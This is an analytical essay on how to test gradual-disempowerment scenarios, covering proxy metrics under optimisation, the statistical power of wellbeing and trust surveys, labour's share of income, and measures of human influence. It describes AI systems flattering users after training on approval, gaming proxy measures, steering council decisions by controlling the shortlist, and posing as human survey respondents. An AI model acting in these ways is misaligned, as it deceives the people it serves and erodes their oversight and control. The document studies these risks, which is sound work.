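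The main weakness of all three experiments is that AI models did the judging. Aouad and colleagues show how closely a small model's judgments of answers match a large model's, but not whether the answers helped anyone. People's own approval can also be a poor guide to whether an answer helped them. OpenAI discovered this when it trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings and the model became flattering.

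In at least one test with human judges, engagement was a poor measure of what people wanted. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm, which aimed for engagement, showed more angry and hostile political posts, and users said they did not prefer the political posts it picked. This is fairly direct evidence of Goodhart drift in a system that hundreds of millions of people used. However, the study covers one company's feed at one time, and what people say they want to read is itself only a proxy for what is good for them.

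AI lacks a study like the one in Texas, in which developers compete hard to raise a number and somebody later checks an outcome they could not manipulate. Until there are several such studies, the evidence from AI that proxies can fail under pressure will be much stronger than the evidence that they can stay accurate.

### What kept the good proxies honest

Proxies held up best where the easiest way to improve the number was to improve the real thing. Lowering blood pressure protects arteries whatever the doctor's motives, and the weakest Texas schools had no easy way to game the measure. AI optimisation threatens this condition because it is so good at finding ways to game measures. In the tutoring example, a city that compares 20 programmes has only about a 2% chance of including one that leaks the answers. A system that generates and tests 10,000 variations of a programme, scored the same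 way, will produce about ten that leak the answers and will almost certainly rank them at the top.

AI can also make honest improvement cheaper. If a tutoring system can teach fractions well for a few pence, its developer has less reason to cheat. The danger is greatest for goals like wisdom or good government, which nobody knows how to produce but which are easy to imitate convincingly.

The held-out measures that worked were also ones that whoever was pursuing the proxy could not manipulate. A teacher in Texas could not alter a former pupil's wages, and a drug company cannot change the fact that a patient had a stroke. An AI system that talks to people all day can influence their opinions, including their opinion of the system, so asking users whether it has helped them is a weak check. Exams set by outsiders, medical records and tax records are better. Even these can become less reliable,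 because a developer who keeps whichever version does best on an outside exam has begun to optimise for that exam.

Measuring outcomes can also take too long. Texas introduced its ratings in 1993, and Deming and colleagues published their results in 2016. Companies replace their AI models every few months, so a measure that takes twenty years will describe systems that people stopped using long ago. CAST needed only ten months because the harm was large and deaths are easy to count.

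AI should make checking cheaper. Chicago could afford to retest only about 120 classrooms a year, when perhaps 200 were cheating. Jacob and Levitt's program found the classrooms most likely to be cheating by comparing more answer sheets than a person would have had time to. Similar programs could look for odd patterns in the work of AI systems, as long as the systems had not learned to avoid producing them.

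A company that sells AI tutors could provide the missing evidence. Each year for five years, researchers would randomly give some schools the newest version of the tutor and others a version from two years earlier. A year later, outside examiners would test the pupils with an exam that the company never sees. If the newer version always did better on both the company's own metrics and the outside exam, those metrics would have held up as a proxy for learning under several rounds of strong optimisation. For illustration, suppose this result has a probability of 0.3 if the welfare-loss version is true and 0.6 if it is false. The first figure is fairly high because Christiano expects people to repair proxies successfully in the early years, and because learning is easier to measure than most of what people want. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, which lowers a 20% probability for the welfare-loss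 version to about 11%. The probability of the influence-loss version would hardly change, because children could still learn well in a society where their parents had lost influence.

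## Whether wellbeing and trust surveys could detect a slow decline

Surveys of life satisfaction and trust in others could serve as a held-out measure for testing the welfare-loss version. If the answers stay steady for years while AI takes over more work and decisions, a sceptic might reasonably cite them against that version. But steady answers are evidence only if the survey would have detected the predicted decline, and a single year's interviews in one country can miss quite a large one.

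### What the surveys ask

The Gallup World Poll asks people to picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst, and to say which step they are on. The European Social Survey asks people to rate their satisfaction with life as a whole, also from 0 to 10. The US General Social Survey asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy.

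Social trust means trust in people in general. The General Social Survey asks whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful, and researchers usually report the share who choose the first answer. The European Social Survey puts the same two statements at the ends of a scale from 0 to 10.

| Survey | People per country in each wave | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup World Poll | About 1,000 in most countries | Twice a year to every two years, depending on the country |
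| European Social Survey | Effective sample of at least 1,500, with exceptions | Every two years since 2002 |
| General Social Survey | 3,309 in 2024 | Usually every two years |

The European figure comes from the European Social Survey's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The American figure comes from *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample* (Wells, Sparkman and Bautista, 2026) and leaves out some extra interviews with minority groups. The General Social Survey does not put every question to everyone, so a trust figure may come from fewer people than the table suggests.

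### The smallest change two waves can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a significant change when a true change of a given size exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change for which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

Suppose researchers interview n people in each of two years and compare the averages. If they could draw a simple random sample, the sampling variance of each average would be the variance of people's answers divided by n. Real surveys are less precise, because researchers give some respondents more weight than others and often interview several people in the same neighbourhood. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference between the averages is

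√(2 × variance × design effect / n)

By the usual 5% standard, the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true change of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time, since chance pushes the estimate down as often as up. For an 80% chance, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The two numbers add up to 2.8, so

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 × variance × design effect / n)

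With 1,000 people per wave, a standard deviation of 2 points and a design effect of 1.5, the smallest change a survey could reliably detect between two waves is about 0.31 points. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, rank countries by their average answers to the ladder question. The United States is 23rd, and losing 0.31 points would put it 42nd.

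The assumed design effect is, if anything, a little low. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), which describes the 2025 World Poll, gives 1.54 for Britain, 1.80 for the United States and 1.90 for Germany. Those figures cover only the weighting. In countries where interviewers go door to door, they typically interview about ten people in each small area, and neighbours tend to give similar answers. A correlation of 0.1 between neighbours' answers would multiply the design effect by 1.9. Kenya's weighting figure of 1.28 would then become 2.4, and its minimum detectable effect would be about 0.39 points.

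For a yes-or-no question, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. If about 30% of people say that most people can be trusted, the variance is 0.21. With 2,000 people per wave and a design effect of 1.5, the minimum detectable effect is about 5 percentage points.

### Ten years of waves

A gradual scenario predicts a trend, which researchers can estimate from every survey wave, not just the first and last. More waves help a great deal, but they also introduce a second source of error. A country's true average moves a little each year because of things like elections, inflation and bad winters. These shocks affect the whole country, so interviewing more people doesn't reduce the error they cause.

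For illustration, let the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 points and be independent from year to year. The variance of each wave's average is then

4 × 1.5 / 1,000 + 0.1² = 0.006 + 0.01 = 0.016

Well over half of this is due to the shocks. When researchers fit a straight line through T annual waves, the standard error of its slope is

√(0.016 / S), where S = T(T² − 1) / 12

S measures how spread out the survey waves are in time, and it grows roughly with the cube of the number of waves. For ten waves, S is 82.5 and the standard error is 0.0139. The smallest detectable decline is 2.8 times the standard error, or about 0.039 points a year. Detecting a steady decline of 0.05 points a year takes nine waves, by which time average life satisfaction has already fallen by 0.4 points.

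The table shows what happens with larger samples.

| People per wave | Smallest decline that ten waves detect (points a year) | Waves needed to detect 0.05 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 8 |
| Unlimited | 0.031 | 8 |
| 1,000, if there were no shocks | 0.024 | 7 |

Interviewing ten times as many people would let researchers detect a slow decline one year sooner, and interviewing the entire country would not speed this up any further. Researchers would then know each year's average exactly, but they still wouldn't know how much of its movement was due to a shock.

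The threshold of 0.31 points is for detecting whether people were less satisfied in one wave's year than in another's. To detect a fall in the underlying level, researchers also have to allow for shocks in both years, which raises the threshold to about 0.5 points.

These figures are slightly optimistic. The multiplier of 2.8 applies only if researchers already know how large the shocks are. If they have to estimate this from the same ten waves, the multiplier is about 3.2, and detecting a decline of 0.05 points a year takes ten waves instead of nine. Shocks can also last for more than a year, and a run of bad years looks much like a trend. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, calculated how much this delays detection for measurements such as ozone and ultraviolet light. In one of their examples of monthly data, detecting a trend takes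 16.3 years if each month's deviation is independent of the last, and 23.4 years if the correlation between them is 0.5. In the survey example, the same correlation between one year's shock and the next would raise the smallest decline detectable in ten waves from 0.039 to about 0.049 points a year.

A larger survey run every two years can detect a slow decline as quickly as a smaller annual one. With an effective sample of 1,500 and the same shocks, the European Social Survey would need five waves to detect a decline of 0.05 a year. Those five waves span eight years, the same as nine annual waves of the smaller survey.

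Adding countries to a survey helps detect a slow decline more than adding respondents does, provided the countries experience different shocks. If the same decline were under way in twenty countries with independent shocks, surveys could detect it in the countries' combined average in four annual waves. Detection would take six waves if half the variance of the shocks were common to all twenty, as it might be in a decade with a pandemic or a worldwide recession.

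### When "no significant decline" is evidence

A survey that finds no significant change in life satisfaction from one year to the next is weak evidence against a slow decline. If satisfaction were falling by 0.05 points a year, two waves of 1,000 people would have a 93% chance of showing no significant change, even without any shocks. If satisfaction were stable, the chance would be 95%. The likelihood ratio is 0.93/0.95, so someone who gave such a decline a 20% chance before the survey should still give it more than 19% afterwards.

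An equivalence test asks a more useful question: do the data rule out a decline large enough to matter? Researchers first choose the smallest decline they would care about, then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the trend. If the whole interval lies above that decline, they can reject it at the 5% level. (A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, and only the side with the declines matters here.)

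Suppose the smallest decline that matters is 0.05 points a year, or half a point per decade, and that after five annual waves the estimated trend is a decline of 0.005 a year. With the sampling error and shocks assumed above, the 90% interval runs from a decline of 0.071 to a rise of 0.061. The trend is not significant, but the data are compatible with a decline larger than 0.05. If the estimate is the same after ten waves, the interval runs from a decline of 0.028 to a rise of 0.018. The trend is still not significant, but researchers can rule out a decline of 0.05 or more.

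The number of survey waves needed depends on the margin, which is the rate of decline researchers want to rule out. In a country where nothing was changing, ten waves would very probably rule out a decline of 0.05 a year, but researchers would need fifteen for an 80% chance of ruling out 0.02 a year. A decline of 0.02 a year adds up to one point in fifty years, which is more than the gap between first and twentieth place in the current ranking. For the test to be fair, researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data.

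Passing such a test is weaker evidence against the welfare-loss version than against a decline during those ten years, because the early years can be good in that version too and the decline might not have begun. Suppose a country has a 0.6 probability of passing over the next ten years if the welfare-loss version is true and a 0.85 probability if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.7, so a pass would lower a 20% probability of that version to 15%. The probability of the influence-loss version would hardly change, since people without influence could still be content.

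### How large real changes have been

Losing a job is one of the worst common events for life satisfaction. Studies of individuals often find that unemployment goes with a fall of between half a point and one point on a 0-to-10 scale. If the fall is roughly 0.7 points, another 5% of adults losing their jobs would lower the national average by only 0.035 points, about a ninth of what two survey waves can detect. Even in Kasirzadeh's 2040 thought experiment, where nearly 40% of jobs have gone, the direct effect would be modest. If 60% of adults had been working, about a quarter of all adults would lose 0.7 points each, and the average would fall by about 0.17.

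This calculation leaves out people who keep their jobs but fear losing them, so the real effect would probably be larger. But it shows how an average can hide serious harm to a minority.

The economist Angus Deaton studied the effects of the 2008 financial crisis using a Gallup poll that interviewed about 1,000 Americans every day, a far larger sample than that of Gallup's World Poll. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012), he reported that people's evaluations of their lives fell sharply in the autumn of 2008 but had largely recovered by the end of 2010, when unemployment was still high. He concluded that even large economic shocks are likely to have small, hard-to-detect effects on these measures.

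Helliwell and colleagues describe national life evaluations as remarkably stable during the COVID-19 pandemic, and credit people's kindness and their ability to stay in touch online. In Britain, however, the Office for National Statistics found that average life satisfaction fell from 7.66 in the year to March 2020 to 7.39 in the following year. Its survey was large enough to be confident that the fall was real, but two waves of a standard survey of 1,000 people would have had only about a 70% chance of detecting it. One year of a gradual decline would be much harder to detect than the effect of a pandemic that closed schools and kept families apart, and far below what a standard survey can pick up from one year to the next.

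The surveys detect change much better over longer periods. Helliwell and colleagues compared 2006–2010 with 2023–2025 in 136 countries and found significant gains in 79, significant losses in 41 and no significant change in 16. Eight countries, mostly in or near zones of major conflict, lost more than one point. Among Western industrial countries, 15 had significant losses and four had significant gains.

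Their most relevant result is that average life evaluations among people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell by 0.86 points between the two periods. The midpoints of the periods are about 16 years apart, so the decline averaged roughly 0.05 points a year, the same as in the worked example. Existing surveys can therefore detect a decline of that speed, given enough years and several countries.

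A decline in young people's wellbeing would be easy to miss in any one country's average. If one adult in seven is under 25, and nobody else's answers change, a fall of 0.86 points among the young lowers the national average by just 0.12. Looking at young people separately avoids this dilution but leaves about 140 respondents per wave, so a comparison of two waves can reliably detect only changes of about 0.8 points or more. Researchers therefore have to combine several years or countries to detect smaller changes. They also have to decide beforehand which groups to examine, because someone who checks twenty groups will usually find a statistically significant change in at least one of them by chance.

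Helliwell and colleagues base their rankings on three-year averages. This makes the rankings more precise, but it mutes the effect of a sudden event and means a real change takes three annual reports to appear in full.

Trust has also moved slowly. The share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted fell from about 46% in 1972 to about 34% in 2018. At that average rate, the share takes 19 years to fall by 5 points, the smallest drop that a comparison of two waves can detect. Researchers who also used every wave in between would need about 16 years, even without yearly shocks.

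### Changing how people answer

Detecting a decline of a few hundredths of a point a year requires a survey that stays the same for a decade or more. All three surveys have recently changed how they collect answers, at least in some countries.

Interviewers for the General Social Survey used to visit people at home. In 2021, because of the pandemic, most respondents filled in a questionnaire online, and since 2022 they have been able to answer online, in person or, if necessary, by phone. The share of Americans calling themselves very happy fell from about 30% in 2018 to about 20% in 2021. That drop is far larger than the 5 points detectable by comparing two waves, but the pandemic and the new method came at the same time, and people may be less inclined to call themselves very happy without an interviewer present. NORC, which runs the survey, recommends in *What's New in 2024* that anyone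 reporting results since 2021 mention that apparent changes may come from the new methods.

The problem persisted after the pandemic. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares answers to 143 attitude questions in 2022 and 2024 with those from 2016 to 2018. On 70% of the questions, answers given to interviewers were closer to the earlier answers than online answers were. Adjusting for differences in age, education and similar traits did not remove the pattern. Opinions may have changed since 2018, so the answers closest to the old ones are not necessarily the most accurate. Still, comparing the old interviews with new online answers would often show more change than comparing them with new interviews.

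Changing a survey's method can add years to the time needed to detect a trend. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that a sudden jump in a series, such as one caused by a new instrument, can increase that time by 50% or more, because researchers have to estimate the size of the jump as well as the trend. In the survey example, changing the method halfway through ten annual waves doubles the smallest detectable decline, from 0.039 to 0.079 points a year. With a change halfway through, detecting a decline of 0.05 points a year takes 14 waves instead of nine.

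The usual remedy is to run both methods side by side for a while. The European Social Survey is moving from face-to-face interviews to self-completed questionnaires, and UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026) describes the change in Britain. Researchers randomly chose addresses for each method and aimed for 1,113 responses by each. The design is good, but the comparison also has sampling error. With a standard deviation of 2 and a design effect of 1.5, the comparison would measure the jump in life satisfaction between methods to within about 0.2 points, which equals four years of decline at 0.05 points a year. If the jump is about the same size in every country, researchers can combine the countries' results and measure it much more precisely.

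Small changes to a questionnaire matter too. Deaton found that Americans rated their lives lower when the interviewer had just asked them about politics.

### Who answers

Most people pollsters contact in rich countries do not take part. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that the 2025 World Poll had median response rates of 3% in Northern and Western Europe and 12% in the United States and Canada, compared with about 70% in much of Africa. The General Social Survey's response rate was 44.6% in 2024, far higher than the World Poll's in North America.

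A low response rate does not distort a trend if the people who answer always differ from the rest by the same amount. Suppose 3% of people answer, and they are 0.3 points more satisfied than those who don't. The survey then overstates the national average by 0.29 points every year, but the trend is still correct. If the difference grows to 0.6 points over ten years, the survey adds a false rise of 0.29 points, enough to hide nearly all of a real decline of 0.03 points a year. Researchers adjust their samples to match the population's age, sex and often education, but this does not remove the error if unhappy people of every age and education level have become less willing to talk to pollsters.

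Trust surveys are especially prone to nonresponse bias, since people who distrust strangers have a reason not to answer a stranger's questions. Suppose 30% of a country trusts others, and 6% of trusting people respond to the survey but only 4% of the rest do. The survey will show that 39% are trusting. If actual trust then falls to 25% and the response rate among distrustful people falls to 3%, the survey will show a rise to 40%. A shorter follow-up survey of people who refused, with a large payment for taking part, would help researchers notice this.

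### What a seven means

People may also change how they use the scale. The top of the ladder represents the best possible life for the person answering. If AI makes people imagine much better lives, someone whose circumstances have not changed might move from a seven to a six. The opposite error is more worrying for anyone testing the welfare-loss version, because people who gradually get used to less may keep answering seven.

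Researchers can test for this by asking people each year to rate the same short description of an imaginary person's life. If the ratings change, people are using the scale differently. Researchers can also ask about specific experiences. Helliwell and colleagues report that worry, sadness and anger, taken together, have become more common in every region of the world, even though life evaluations rose in most countries. Someone could cite the emotions to argue that life was getting worse, or the life evaluations to argue that it was getting better, so a fair test has to name its measure in advance.

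### Answers written by AI

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI program that Westwood built to fill in online surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and bots. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

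The experiment shows that such fraud is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and two follow-up papers overstate the danger and treat different risks as one. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies online survey respondents, and another used to advise it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study also co-written by Prolific employees found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated such data. An outside researcher called that study rigorous but thought organised fraud by humans, some of them using chatbots, was a broader problem.

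The main wellbeing surveys are less exposed to fake respondents than most online research. The risk is greatest in opt-in panels, where anyone can sign up to answer surveys for money and one person might run hundreds of fake accounts. Of the 140 countries and territories in the 2025 World Poll, only China had an opt-in online sample. The European and American surveys invite people or addresses chosen at random, so people cannot sign themselves up.

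An invited person can still hand the questionnaire to an AI assistant, and this will be easier as surveys move away from interviewers. Even a small share of such answers could hide a slow decline. If 5% of answers came from AI and were 2 points higher than those people would have given themselves, the average would rise by 0.1 points, enough to offset two years of decline at 0.05 points a year. A growing share could hide the decline for much longer.

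Surveys could guard against AI-generated answers by sending interviewers to a random part of the sample every year. This would also help measure how changes in survey methods affect the results. An interviewer can confirm that a person is answering, but not what has shaped the answer. If companies begin to train AI companions to make users say they are satisfied with their lives, the answers will no longer be a held-out measure, even if every respondent is human and sincere.

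## Direct measures of human influence

Even a perfect wellbeing survey could not show whether people are losing influence, because in the influence-loss version they may be content. Testing that version requires measures of who makes decisions and whether those decisions take effect. Kulveit and colleagues propose several such measures, but warn that researchers often lack an outside reference point for judging how well a whole economy or state serves people. They do not say which results would count against their account, so the table lists some candidates.

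| Indicator | Reading that would count against the scenarios | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output | None by itself | A high share is compatible with people directing the work |
| Labour's share of income | Steady or rising while AI does more of the work | Unions, trade and accounting also affect it |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Levels off even though AI would decide more cheaply | Owners may delegate on purpose and keep control of the goals |
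| Unsupervised AI spending | People set limits, and lower them after mistakes | A firm may supervise budgets instead of purchases |
| Human-made share of popular culture | Audiences keep choosing human work when AI work is cheaper and as good | Human authors may use AI throughout |
| Complexity of law | Lawmakers can still explain what they voted for | Much law was too complicated for most people before AI |

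National accounts divide income between labour and capital, so whatever an AI system earns counts as income for its owner. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to count AI's share separately. That figure would mostly show how strong a test the other indicators provide. If people still ran companies and wrote popular songs, that would be weak evidence against the scenarios if AI produced 2% of output, but strong evidence if it produced 60%.

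The complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether people can understand the law, and it would be easy to game. A parliament that wanted a better score could pass short laws and leave the details to regulations. A more direct test would be to give legislators ten imaginary cases and ask them how a bill they had just passed would apply to each.

### Labour's share of American income

Labour's share has a long official record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines it as workers' pay in a sector divided by the value of the sector's output. The share for American businesses outside farming fell to a record low in the spring of 2026, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

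More than half of the decline since 2000 had happened by about 2010, too early for today's AI to have caused it. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates the start of the decline to 2001.

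GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs overseas, and more recently to automation and possibly AI. Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from the way businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). For example, a dentist who owns an incorporated practice can take the same earnings as salary or as profit, and only the salary counts as pay.

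International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives an even lower figure. It reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the country is on track for its first year below half since records began in 1929. But this measure covers the whole economy and leaves out the self-employed, so the three-point gap between the two figures does not mean that workers' share fell that much in one quarter.

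Pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If the economy doubled in size while labour's share fell from 52.8% to 40%, workers' total income would still rise by about half. That would ease concerns about welfare loss but be consistent with what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

If labour's share of income were still 55% when AI could do most office work, that would be hard to reconcile with gradual loss-of-control scenarios, in which much of people's influence comes from being needed. The same figure in 2028 would be weak evidence against them, because in these scenarios labour's share falls gradually as AI replaces workers, and much of that replacement might still be to come.

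### Using AI and losing power

Krueger objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many proposed measures do not distinguish uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. Suppose two programmers have AI write all their code, so both score 100% on any measure of adoption. One decides what the program should do, can tell when it does something else, and gets it fixed, while the other ships whatever the AI produces and cannot explain any of it.

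Delegating decisions to AI can increase human control. A company's owners might get more of what they want by letting a reliable AI system choose suppliers than by choosing badly themselves. Both AI's share of corporate decisions and the owners' influence would then rise.

Krueger suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews of people who use AI in a particular job. Krueger also lists possible signs of lost power besides rubber-stamping, such as people no longer being able to predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has a kind of power that someone choosing among AI-generated pictures may lack.

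Researchers have also defined power formally, roughly as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Krueger objects to using this as a target for AI systems because someone given a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons has not gained much. A commenter similarly notes that a programming language for manipulating sound waves can produce any sound, but most composers would get further with a piano. A good measure should therefore reflect what people can actually do with a system, including whether they understand it well enough to use it.

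### Who decides, and from which options

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, measure influence by who can settle a decision. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. On a five-person council that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

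Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency, which the council can illustrate.

- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part. If the council automates two members' work and abolishes their seats, any two of the remaining three people can decide.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power. If two systems get votes alongside the five people, a majority takes four votes. Of the 35 minimal coalitions, 30 now include at least one AI system. Four people can still win by themselves, but three no longer can.
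- Agenda control: AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

Someone who only counted votes would miss agenda control. Suppose the original five council members are deciding what to do with an empty site and rank four options as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | Park | Housing | Warehouse | Landfill |
| Two members | Housing | Park | Warehouse | Landfill |

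The park would beat any other option in a council vote, but an AI system reviews the proposals first and chooses two for the ballot. It shortlists the warehouse and the landfill, and the council unanimously chooses the warehouse, even though every member would have preferred the park or housing. By changing the shortlist, the system could get any outcome except the landfill without casting a vote or changing anyone's mind.

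All ten minimal coalitions in the council chamber still consist of people, and nobody has overridden anything. But if the shortlisting counts as part of the decision, even all five members acting together can no longer get the park. Coalition measures therefore have to cover the whole process, from collecting proposals to the final vote.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded. The council could occasionally check for this by picking, say, 60 past decisions at random, reviewing all the discarded proposals and voting again. If no result changed, the shortlist probably altered fewer than 5% of all decisions. Members would also need to write down some ideas of their own before seeing the shortlist, since the system may never have suggested the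 best option. Boudreaux does something similar before asking an AI model for advice, out of concern about accepting whatever it offers.

The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux describes this as AI systems being in control and having to decide to give power back. But the formal condition also fits a human dictator, or a council that requires unanimity, where the only decisive coalition is everyone. A government could therefore move closer to the terminal state by giving every citizen a veto. Whether people have lost power depends on the size and membership of the coalition.

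Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions and tests of whether organisations could restore human decision-making. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions. Such an audit would count against the scenarios only if it found that the coalitions remained large, human and varied as AI took on more of the work, and that restoring discarded options rarely changed the result.

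### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at individuals rather than groups, which RAND's model concerns. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four co-authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment."

Under this definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, a chatbot might tell someone deciding whether to support a development that the forest on the site is scrubland. Or the person might know about the forest and want to protect it, but have a chatbot draft a public comment that misstates this view. Losing a skill does not necessarily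 count as disempowerment, because people who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to get where they want to go.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation could have one of these effects. One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three kinds of potential:

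- Reality distortion: a severe case might be a chatbot confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion: a severe case is a user who systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot.
- Action distortion: a severe case is a user who hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe categories, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. The other two each appeared in more than 0.01%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

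Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so asking people whether they have lost power will miss some of the worst cases.

These rates probably miss some cases, because people who come to regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. They could also be too high, because small errors matter when counting something so rare. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but if the process wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. A rate per conversation also doesn't show whether many people have one bad conversation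 each or a few people have hundreds.

The study also examined a different dataset of conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not know whether the models caused the rise. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

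Users were also more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Training on user approval helped make GPT-4o more flattering, and a company that trains on these ratings could similarly make the problem worse without intending to.

Anthropic could find out whether the rise is real by rating a random sample of conversations each month with the same classifier and publishing the results. If people brought more of their personal decisions to Claude for several years while the rate fell, that would count against the idea that relying on AI steadily erodes people's judgment. It would be weaker evidence about people's influence over society, because someone can have accurate beliefs and act on their own values without affecting what a government does.

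### What majorities could do before AI

Showing that people have lost influence requires knowing how much they had before, and most people never had much control over their societies. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to shut down a data centre and stop running an AI model, they could not reliably make this happen, partly because the law protects the company from sudden popular demands. Even a much larger majority would struggle to do it quickly. Companies broke laws and wealthy people bought influence long before AI could have been responsible.

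Majorities also have some power. When most voters care strongly about an issue, their representatives have good reason to pass a law, and laws can have large effects. Majorities have less influence when the most powerful people want something different from everyone else.

Australia's government kept Robodebt, a scheme that relied on simple averaging, for almost three years after heavy public criticism. So if a government in 2035 takes three years to withdraw a faulty AI system, the delay alone will not show that people have less influence than they used to.

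Researchers could establish a baseline by using old opinion polls to list policies that a clear majority supported, then recording what share became law within four years. Suppose the share was 40% between 2005 and 2020. If it was still about 40% in the 2030s, majorities would, by this measure, have kept roughly the influence they had. With about 80 policies from each period, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%. They would also need to check whether AI had changed what people wanted, since a government that follows public opinion gives people little control if its own AI systems shape that opinion.

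Kulveit and colleagues answer the claim that none of this is new by arguing that even the most brutal governments of the past needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. If that is right, researchers should look for a stable record of majorities getting their way and also ask whether governments still need their citizens.

### If a few people keep control

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI systems reliably do what people want, power would probably become extremely concentrated among a few people.

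If wages disappear, the income will go to whoever owns the companies, computers and land. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it. People with money would also still shape culture by choosing what to watch and read, even if AI produced nearly all of it.

As for the state, Davidson asks how competition would disempower the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to negotiate. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation. Davidson guesses that the loss of all human power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned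 AI.

Davidson also tries to make the best case for the universal version, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, around twenty leading companies in several rival blocs sell AI systems that are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. Using these systems gives people a competitive advantage, so they adopt beliefs that justify using them, such as the view that AI systems deserve resources for their own projects. Many prefer AI that plays down the long-term downsides. People who want the truth build fewer companies and gradually control less of the economy. Eventually even the rich lose most of their power, without anyone having seized it.

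Continued control by a small elite would refute the claim that humanity as a whole loses control, but not the claim that most people do. The influence-loss version of the scenario would still have come true for most people.

Suppose someone gives the universal version a 4% chance and the concentrated version 16%, for a total of 20%. Suppose also that in 2045 a few dozen executives and politicians still plainly direct the most capable AI systems. For illustration, say this observation has a probability of 0.2 under the universal version, and 0.9 if the concentrated version or neither is true. The universal version then falls from 4% to about 1%, while the concentrated version stays at about 16%, so the total falls only to about 17%.

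The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates the difference on a small scale. Humans were clearly in control, since a few officials and executives withdrew the model from everyone and restored it within weeks, but customers such as Legion had no control over the decision and could only sue.

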